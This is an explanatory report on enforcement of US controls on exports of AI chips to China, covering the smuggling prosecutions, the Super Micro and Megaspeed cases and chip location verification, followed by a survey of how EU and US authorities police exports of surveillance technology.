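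When BIS agents suspect a violation, they can subpoena records and detain shipments. Minor cases often end with a warning letter. In more serious ones, BIS can fine a company even for an honest mistake. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar the company from exporting. Companies that report their own violations usually pay much less.

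The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases and must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully. The maximum penalty under the Export Control Reform Act is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, although other laws allow larger fines and the seizure of profits. For an illegal sale worth $100 million, BIS could impose a civil penalty of $200 million without proving intent.

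### Agents and inspectors

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, which has to pay for licensing as well as enforcement. For 2027, the Commerce Department asked for nearly $152 million to add 290 enforcement agents and 23 support staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is about $485,000 per post. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the agents would bring in far more in fines than they cost.

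BIS stations only about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, although most of the smuggling routes that prosecutors have described run through Southeast Asia. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20% at the bureau and a fall of about 25% in the number of licences processed.

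### The smuggling prosecutions

Four of the main American cases are:

| Court | Goods and alleged route | Charges and known pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, shipped through Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Tampa | Hundreds of Nvidia chips, bought through a property company and shipped through Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged in November 2025 |
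| Houston | $160 million of H100s and H200s, relabelled in an American warehouse | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two more men charged |
| New York | $510 million of Super Micro servers, shipped through Southeast Asia | Three men charged in March 2026; one pleaded guilty in November |

Some of these charges have since led to convictions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants across these cases and a fifth, and reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

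In the Los Angeles case, the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, because chips for Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the exporters knew the chips were going on to China. BIS's November 2026 rule makes such cases easier to prove by requiring a licence for the initial shipment as well, unless the buyer is American-owned.

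The other schemes were cruder. Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, the buyer in the Tampa case, had never completed a property deal. They also say that workers in Houston replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. The $160 million in the Houston case covers both exports and attempted exports, as a June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee states. It is sometimes described, less accurately, as the value of chips that reached China, as in a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo.

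These trials have become harder for prosecutors because defence lawyers can ask a jury why smuggling H200s threatens national security if the President has approved selling them to China. A former Justice Department supervisor quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* suggested that prosecutors might have to call a Commerce licensing officer to explain what the law still required. Legally, a policy of granting some licences does not excuse an exporter who never applied for one, but jurors may still wonder how serious the offence was.

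### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns AI servers that Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds around Nvidia chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Steven Chang, a former general manager of its Taiwanese branch, and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

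Sun's plea agreement of 12 November 2026 covers four counts and obliges him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not been arrested. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

EconoTimes reports that the group allegedly deceived inspectors. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say that the real machines had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw non-working dummies. One auditor was staying with a buyer instead of attending the inspection.

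The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for that December. A recording from the evening before the inspection allegedly shows Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them from one machine to another. Sun is also accused of answering the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

If the allegations are true, counting boxes and reading labels is a poor way to check for diversion. An inspector would have to switch on the servers and read each chip's identifier electronically.

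### Settlements with chip-tool and software companies

The largest penalties have come from established companies, which can afford to pay them and keep records that investigators can subpoena. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold about $45 million of design tools to a front for the National University of Defense Technology, and some employees knew who the real customer was. BIS had put the military university on the Entity List over its work on supercomputers for nuclear simulation.

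In February 2026 Applied Materials, a maker of chip manufacturing machines, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million. It had sent equipment to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, without the required licences. The penalty was the maximum allowed, twice the shipments' value of about $126 million. BIS has collected more in a few other cases, including $1 billion from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and $300 million from Seagate in 2023 over hard drives sold to Huawei.

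GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, paid a much smaller penalty in 2024, $500,000 for 74 unlicensed shipments worth $17 million to a company affiliated with SMIC. BIS gave GlobalFoundries credit for reporting its own mistake.

All these settlements came years after the first illegal shipments. They may deter other large companies, which have reputations and American business to protect, but a trader who sets up a shell company for a few deals has much less to lose from a civil fine.

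### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

The biggest known leak may have been of TSMC-made silicon to Huawei, rather than of smuggled Nvidia chips. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found the silicon inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, although Huawei had been barred from using TSMC since 2020. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, stopped supplying the company and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

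The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Each has roughly a third of an H100's computing power, so if most of them worked, together they equaled more than half a million H100s.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and that the penalty could exceed $1 billion. No settlement or charge appears to be public so far. The central issue is presumably what TSMC knew or should have asked about its customer. BIS issued its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025 largely in response to this case.

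### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In a letter to Lutnick, Republican senator Cotton (2025) described it as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) show that Megaspeed spent at least $4.8 billion on hardware with Nvidia technology in it from June 2024 to February 2026.

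The American investigation began in 2024. The Commerce Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes what followed. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither department has disclosed what the agents found on their visit.

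Nvidia did its own checks. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that all the hardware was where it should be, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). A month later it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 more chips through server makers than Nvidia had told US officials.

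Nvidia's account of cutting off Megaspeed also has a gap. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the block. They may have come from a server maker that had bought them earlier. Nvidia says the block is still in place and that Commerce has since allowed it to send only parts and replacements. But Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

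None of this, including the inventory problems, proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers rented them, Megaspeed may have broken no American rule at the time, though BIS now disputes that reading of the rules then in force. But under the headquarters test, the sales themselves needed licences if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China.

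### Jensen Huang's testimony

Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, according to the company.

On 1 December two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 11 hours behind closed doors. According to the Republican majority's summary, he couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had done or why it had stopped selling (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had gone to China, after earlier denying it (Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026, has both parties' accounts). The committees released the full transcript on 4 December (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*,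 2026).

Huang told Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, at a public hearing on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said this happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

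That defence rests on what Nvidia believed, so it depends on what Nvidia was told and what it should have found out. Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without an "is informed" letter and before BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. But investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records a month earlier, which was a fairly strong warning. Huang also said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports. A company selling billions of dollars of chips to one customer could reasonably have looked for those affiliates sooner.

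At a hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling. "Not that I recall," he replied, according to CBS News. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, though that is less reassuring if nobody has interviewed him.

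### Did Commerce leaders hold cases back?

Several former officials say the Commerce Department's leaders obstructed their own investigators. Dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips going to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to a CBS News investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators became so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI. One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), others described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

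The allegations in the Megaspeed case are more specific. In 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. According to YAC News's summary of the coverage, investigators received an instruction weeks later to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. They also received a separate order not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction.

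The Commerce Department denies interfering. A BIS spokesman said the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book" and that enforcement is at an all-time high. A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents the same thing and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had called to provide information and help stop illegal shipments.

BIS paused its Megaspeed investigation, as Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) reports, but reportedly did so at the Justice Department's request. Regulators often stand aside for a criminal case, so the pause is weak evidence of interference. The claim that dozens of cases have stalled is more serious. It comes mostly from unnamed former officials, but BIS's record of large fines does not refute it, because a few settlements over old corporate shipments can bring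 in most of the money while new smuggling cases stall.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. The company was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). BIS added it later that month, more than two years after the investigation began.

Commerce's documents could settle some of this. Scott has ordered the department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and has asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Lutnick says he will appear before the Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not.

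### How many chips got through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate. The best-known comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which concluded in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The researchers relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and had to guess how many deals went unreported. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so 140,000 is better treated as an order of magnitude.

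The prosecutions since then give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled, if the allegations are true. The Houston case involved around 5,000 chips, assuming a price of about $30,000 each. A server with eight advanced chips costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so the $510 million of Super Micro servers would have contained between 8,000 and 14,000 chips. The Tampa case and a Taiwanese one bring the total to between 14,000 and 20,000, mostly from late 2024 and 2025. That is about a tenth of the think tank's median estimate for 2024, but prosecutors presumably catch only some of the smugglers.

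The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year, close to the think tank's median. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the $1 billion paid for the rest of the servers. The Super Micro shipments also fell in the same three months, so the two figures may partly cover the same goods.

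The Megaspeed case, which looks like the largest diversion so far, could change these estimates. At the price of the GB300s Megaspeed imported, $4.8 billion would buy about 107,000 chips, and more if many were older models. The estimates for 2025 would have to rise a lot if a large share of the chips went to China, but would not change if they are all in Malaysian data centres.

Chinese universities on American blacklists have obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records cited in Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). Such records are good evidence that chips reach restricted buyers despite the controls, but they don't show how many.

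### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Asian governments enforce their own laws rather than America's, so they often have to treat chip smuggling as a different offence. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The transactions were worth about $390 million. The servers went to Malaysia, and the authorities did not know whether that was their final destination.

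Singapore has also been investigating Megaspeed and Alice Huang since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Singapore says the investigation is unrelated to espionage. In September 2025 it asked the United States for help and received only "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report listed in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). If so, the United States gave little help to one of the inquiries it most needed, since Singaporean police can search offices and question witnesses that American agents can't reach.

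Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transit high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. The rule gives Malaysian customs officers grounds to seize undeclared shipments, which they often lacked before, but it can do little to stop mislabelled servers from leaving the country.

Taiwan has gone furthest towards treating chip diversion as a crime in its own right. It put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted parties in June 2025. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. Seventy-four of the servers allegedly entered China, which would amount to about 600 chips at eight per server.

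### Chips that report where they are

Many proposals for better enforcement aim to make a chip's location verifiable. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress have considered adding to the annual defence bill, would require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted.

The simplest method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to respond to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. Suppose a trusted server is near Johor, in southern Malaysia, where a buyer says its chips are. A response within 5 milliseconds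 shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond.

A smuggler can delay the chip's answer, but that only makes the chip seem further away. Moving stickers would not make it seem closer. To do that, he would have to extract the secret key or leave the part of the chip that signs the message in Malaysia.

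Nvidia has introduced Fleet Intelligence, which Huang says can help verify the identity and location of its chips. It is much weaker than a legal requirement because customers can decline to use it, and smugglers have the most reason to do so. Huang told the Senate that not all customers or countries would accept it.

One objection to mandatory location checks is that foreign buyers may not trust a chip that reports to an American company, fearing it could also spy on them or shut down on command. Huawei would surely advertise that its own chips do not report to one. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and the company replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. A chip that only answers timing messages need not reveal anything about the customer's work, but buyers could not fully verify this.

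Location checks also have practical limits. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, but so can an honest customer with secret data, so a lost connection is grounds for a visit but doesn't prove diversion. The checks also don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be. Still, they would have helped in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia and American officials have spent more than a year trying to establish where the hardware is.

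### More inspectors and paid informants

Hiring more inspectors is the least controversial proposal. One officer for all of Southeast Asia is too few, and a few more would cost little compared with the trade they oversee. But inspectors would still need the host government's permission, and the Super Micro allegations suggest that a buyer with advance notice of a visit can deceive them. More frequent checks would work better if officers could verify the chips electronically.

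Financial rewards might also persuade insiders to report smuggling, which needs warehouse workers, brokers and accountants, any of whom could expose it. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. The US securities regulator has a similar programme. The minimum award on a fine as large as the Applied Materials penalty would be $25 million.

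The rewards would be less useful against small smuggling rings, which may never pay a fine large enough to share. They could also attract many weak tips from rivals and former employees, which agents would have to sort through. If the former Commerce officials are right, the bureau already had dozens of promising leads in 2025. More tips would not have helped if its leaders were unwilling to let agents pursue them.

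## How surveillance exports have been policed and punished

European governments approve most applications to export surveillance tools. None of the best-known cases against European sellers appears to have ended in a criminal conviction under export law. The United States has collected penalties over equipment that reached Syria, but in June 2026 its Supreme Court closed the main route by which foreign victims had tried to sue American suppliers.

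### What EU governments approved

In 2024 companies in the EU filed 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems such as IMSI catchers, 46 for monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. Governments issued 293 licences and refused 13.

Refusals used to be much more common:

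| Year | Licences issued | Refusals | Refusals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44 | 81 | 65% |
| 2020 | 37 | 32 | 46% |
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The counts for 2019 and 2020 come from Bromley and Maletta's *Export Controls and Spyware* (2025), a SIPRI paper, and the later ones from the European Commission's annual reports. Part of the fall is probably due to how the figures were counted. The list of controlled tools grew, and the Commission changed its method for the 2022 figures, which it says are hard to compare with earlier years. A single company could also have raised the number of refusals in 2019 by applying many times for the same doubtful customer.

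Changes in reporting don't easily explain the fall since 2022, because governments have used the same guidelines since then. The figures don't prove that officials became less careful, since companies may have learned which sales to avoid. But nothing in them suggests that the 2021 regulation made licences harder to get.

Governments reported only two applications for phone-extraction and other forensic tools in 2021 and 2022, although Bromley and Maletta found at least 15 companies in the EU that supply them. These tools may fall just short of the technical thresholds on the control list.

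Sweden's export authority gave another reason when Human Rights Watch asked about MSAB, a Swedish maker of phone-extraction tools. It cited the EU's requirement that a cyber-surveillance item be specially designed for covert surveillance. A device that police plug into a seized phone may not meet that requirement. According to trade data, MSAB shipped such tools to India every year from 2023, though Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used them against critics. Sweden also told the organisation that it omits some data from its reports to the Commission for secrecy reasons, so a zero in the EU figures does not always mean that nothing was exported.

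### What they disclose

The 2021 regulation requires the Commission to publish information each year on export applications by item, issuing country and destination. In 2024 the Commission issued guidelines telling governments to report items and destinations in separate lists. Readers can therefore see that someone applied to export intrusion software and that someone applied to export something to Azerbaijan, but usually not whether this was the same application. The lists also count applications rather than licences, so a country may appear because of a sale that officials refused.

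The Commission defended this in a reply printed in Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), saying that so few companies exported such items that more detailed figures could identify them or breach commercial confidentiality. That is a real possibility in a country with one spyware company, but the regulation calls for these figures, not for the names of companies or products.

Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to the export authorities of all 27 member states. The results were uneven:

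- Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden released documents.
- Authorities in six other countries and two Belgian regions said they had reported no such exports.
- The rest refused or did not answer. Quartz notes that they included France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which Human Rights Watch counts among the significant exporters.

The Netherlands refused to release the data even though its ministry publishes a version of it. The Dutch and Slovenian authorities had asked the Commission how to respond, and their refusals copied its suggested wording almost exactly. Outside the EU, Britain and Switzerland publish enough detail for the public to identify licences for surveillance tools, and Switzerland also publishes licence refusals.

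The documents that became public show why it matters which items go to which countries. Poland licensed telecommunications interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. Human Rights Watch says Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware, against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights abuse and found none.

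Bulgaria's records are more detailed. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) describes licences the government granted between 2018 and 2023 to Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO. The licences covered exports to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, and the customers included intelligence services, armed forces and police. The licensed products included a system that locates mobile subscribers through the phone network, another that intercepts their calls remotely, and a line of IMSI catchers. The records do not show which of these products Circles shipped.

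The Bulgarian economy minister said the country does not allow exports that contradict its human rights commitments. Circles did not respond. The Commission said member states "are solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports". Member states do issue the licences, but the Commission wrote the reporting guidelines that make those decisions hard for outsiders to check.

The Commission may yet change this. *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission was preparing a consultation on export controls that would cover surveillance technology, and that it wanted better and faster data from member states.

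### The unused catch-all

Article 5, the EU's catch-all for unlisted surveillance tools, has had little visible effect. Four years after it began to apply, Bromley and Maletta had found no reports of a government using it to impose a licence requirement on a company, or of a company raising concerns itself. By October 2024, only five member states required a licence on suspicion alone. Governments had never used the procedure for agreeing on and publishing a shared requirement.

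Officials may have sent some notices confidentially, and companies have little reason to report a concern that could lose them a sale. Germany's export office warns in its leaflet on Article 5, which Human Rights Watch quotes, that wilfully ignoring obvious signs may count as awareness. No court appears to have ruled on that interpretation.

EU governments reported 270 breaches of the dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and 144 penalties, up from 122. These totals cover everything from machine tools to chemicals, and the Commission does not say whether any of the penalties involved surveillance exports.

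### Cases under export law

The most serious European attempt to prosecute a surveillance export was against FinFisher, a Munich-based group of companies. The group made FinSpy, spyware that can copy messages and record calls on a phone or computer. By 2013, researchers had found signs of FinSpy in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar. Gamma International, which was then selling the FinFisher software, denied that what the researchers had identified was its product.

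FinSpy later turned up on a website aimed at supporters of a 2017 opposition march in Turkey. EU exporters had needed a licence for such tools since the start of 2015, and the German government said it had not issued any. Four German organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the offices of the companies behind FinSpy in 2020.

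In May 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling surveillance software outside the EU without a licence. The main allegation concerns a 2015 contract, worth about €5 million, to supply Turkey's intelligence service. Prosecutors say the managers concealed the deal by running it through a Bulgarian company and naming a Turkish customs authority as the customer. The companies had become insolvent before the charges, so mainly the managers could still be punished. No verdict appears to be public.

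Italy used licensing rather than prosecution against Hacking Team, a Milan company whose spyware Ethiopia's government had used against journalists abroad. In late 2014 the authorities, citing the risk of repression, told the company that it needed permission for its exports. Emails that a hacker published the next year show that the company lobbied officials and soon resumed exporting. It then held a general licence for many countries until March 2016, when the authorities withdrew the licence and required separate permission for each sale outside the EU.

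That decision made exporting harder for Hacking Team, but it did not punish anyone for the earlier sales. The company maintained that it had followed the law. A new owner took over in 2019 and renamed the business Memento Labs. In October 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky traced spyware used against targets in Russia and Belarus back to Memento. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was the company's and blamed a government customer for using an outdated version.

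Area, another Italian company, was building an interception system for Syria's state telecoms company in 2011, while the Syrian government was shooting protesters. It abandoned the project after Bloomberg reported on it. Some of the equipment was American, so BIS had jurisdiction, and in 2014 Area agreed to pay $100,000 for sending that equipment to Syria without a licence.

Italian investigators searched Area's offices in December 2016 over the same project, and a court ordered the seizure of about €7.7 million. No conviction appears to be public. In January 2017, after human rights groups objected, the Italian authorities revoked a separate licence they had granted Area only months earlier to sell internet surveillance equipment to Egypt.

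### Cases about torture and privacy

The French case against Amesys, by contrast, concerns whether the company helped a government torture people. Amesys signed a contract with Libya in 2007 for technology to intercept and analyse communications, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, and judges began investigating the next year. Investigators did not have to show that Amesys lacked a licence, and the EU had not yet put internet surveillance systems on its control list when Amesys made the sale.

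A second complaint, in 2017, concerned Egypt. The French magazine Télérama had reported that the business changed its shareholders and its name, to Nexa Technologies, and went on to sell to President Sisi's government without objection from the French state. This account comes from *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* by FIDH, a federation of human rights groups and one of the complainants.

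In June 2021 investigating judges indicted four executives, according to FIDH. The charge in the Libyan case was complicity in torture, and the charges in the Egyptian case were complicity in torture and enforced disappearance. A French indictment means the judges have found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but they must still decide whether to order a trial. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the indictments of Amesys and its executives and cancelled those of two employees, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In May 2026 Human Rights Watch described the cases as ongoing. The executives deny the charges.

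The Libyan investigation is now about 14 years old. It is difficult partly because proving complicity means connecting the system to the treatment of particular people, not just showing that the buyer was a dictatorship. Libyan security services that collapsed in 2011 also held much of the evidence.

The only known conviction among these European cases was in Greece. On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, over the use of its Predator spyware against journalists, politicians and business people in Greece. The charges concerned the privacy of communications, not exports. Dilian has indicated he is appealing, according to Human Rights Watch.

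The Greek authorities had treated the exports as legal. In December 2022 the government admitted that it had licensed Intellexa to send Predator to Madagascar. Bromley and Maletta cite this sale as one reason campaigners and parliamentarians criticise EU licensing. A Greek court could punish surveillance of people in Greece, but a victim in Madagascar would first have had to overcome Greece's approval of the sale.

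### Blue Coat equipment in Syria

The United States imposed the largest penalty in these surveillance cases. In 2011 activists and researchers found that Syria was filtering and monitoring its internet with equipment from Blue Coat, a Californian company. Blue Coat had sold it to Computerlinks FZCO, a distributor in Dubai, which had said the customers were in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In April 2013 Computerlinks agreed to pay BIS $2.8 million over three shipments, worth about $1.4 million in total, that it made between October 2010 and May 2011. BIS said the company knew the equipment was going to Syria. BIS did not penalise Blue Coat.

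The case was much simpler than those in Europe because Syria was under an American trade embargo, so almost any American equipment needed a licence. BIS did not have to show that the Syrian police had tortured anyone or that Blue Coat had designed its products for surveillance. The false statements about the customers were good evidence of what the distributor knew. Selling the same equipment to a government that was not under an embargo might have been legal.

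### American companies and Chinese police

The Associated Press investigation of September 2025 concerned much larger sales than the Syrian ones. It found that IBM had worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design China's main policing system. IBM's agents in China also sold its i2 police analysis software to police in Xinjiang. One of those agents, Landasoft, later copied i2 as the basis for a system that marked hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists.

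The reporters relied on classified Chinese plans, leaked emails and marketing material, which are better evidence of what companies offered and sold than of how each product was used. But some of the marketing left little doubt about the intended customers. In 2019, for example, Dell advertised a laptop it had made with a Chinese surveillance company as capable of "all-race recognition".

Companies replied that they had followed the law, and in most cases they may well have, because ordinary servers and software usually needed no licence for China. The investigation therefore embarrassed the companies more than it exposed them to export penalties. IBM said it did not know of any present abuse of its older systems, and that any misuse was outside its control. American officials can stop IBM from sending updates, but they can't recall a copied program that Landasoft has already built.

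Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sued the American company Cisco Systems in California in 2011. They alleged that it had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese authorities find, detain and torture them. Cisco said it had sold standard networking equipment and had not adapted it for repression. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group that supported Cisco in the Supreme Court, stressed that the sales were lawful.

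The claims did not depend on export law, so lawful sales were not necessarily a defence. The plaintiffs sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. One also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. A trial judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court revived part of it in 2023, according to the Daily Journal's *Supreme Court bars Falun Gong suit against Cisco under Alien Tort Statute* (2026).

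The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco on 23 June 2026. It held that courts cannot create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the Court would "close the door" left open by a 2004 decision, Bloomberg Law reports.

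The ruling decided who may sue and left open whether Cisco had helped the persecution. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had overturned precedent and removed almost any meaningful way to sue Americans for complicity in crimes such as torture, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review. The majority suggested that the political branches or foreign bodies might provide redress. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, a critic of the decision notes that American courts will not provide it.

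Unless Congress passes a law that lets victims sue suppliers for aiding torture, the main American tool against such sales is the export licence, and BIS has not adopted the 2024 proposal to require one for many sales to Chinese police. Other laws can still be used against companies that break into devices themselves, as WhatsApp's case against NSO showed, but they are little help against a company that only sells servers or software to the police.

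### Why convictions are rare

The cases used several kinds of law:

| Company or product | Main legal basis | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amesys and Nexa | Complicity in torture; also enforced disappearance for Egypt | Indictments in 2021, no trial |
| FinFisher | German export law | Four managers charged in 2023, no public verdict |
| Hacking Team | Italian licensing decision | General licence withdrawn in 2016 |
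| Area | American and Italian export law | $100,000 paid in the United States; no public conviction in Italy |
| Intellexa | Greek law on private communications | Founder convicted in 2026, appealing |
| Blue Coat equipment | American export law | Distributor paid $2.8 million |
| Cisco | American laws on torture and international wrongs | Suit barred in 2026 |

The United States imposed both export penalties, and both concerned an embargoed country. Export law is easiest to enforce when nearly every sale to a destination needs a licence and the seller has none. Most surveillance sales do not meet those conditions, because the product may not be on a control list or a government may have approved the sale.

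An export licence gives the seller a strong defence. A prosecutor who charges a company over a licensed sale has to argue that the company lied in its application or broke the licence's conditions. Otherwise the case is a complaint about the officials who approved the sale, who rarely face penalties under export laws and may work for the same government as the prosecutor. The known licences in Bulgaria, Greece and Poland are therefore evidence of how governments judged the risk, but they don't show that the sellers committed a crime.

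A corporate group can also choose which EU country to apply to for an export licence. The Carnegie Endowment found that surveillance companies set up offices in EU countries known for weak enforcement, and gave NSO's Bulgarian subsidiaries as an example. Most of the surveillance tools on the EU list need no licence for transfers between member states, so a developer in a strict country can pass its software to a sister company in a lenient one, which then applies for the export licence. The group may have broken no law, as long as it tells the truth about the customer.

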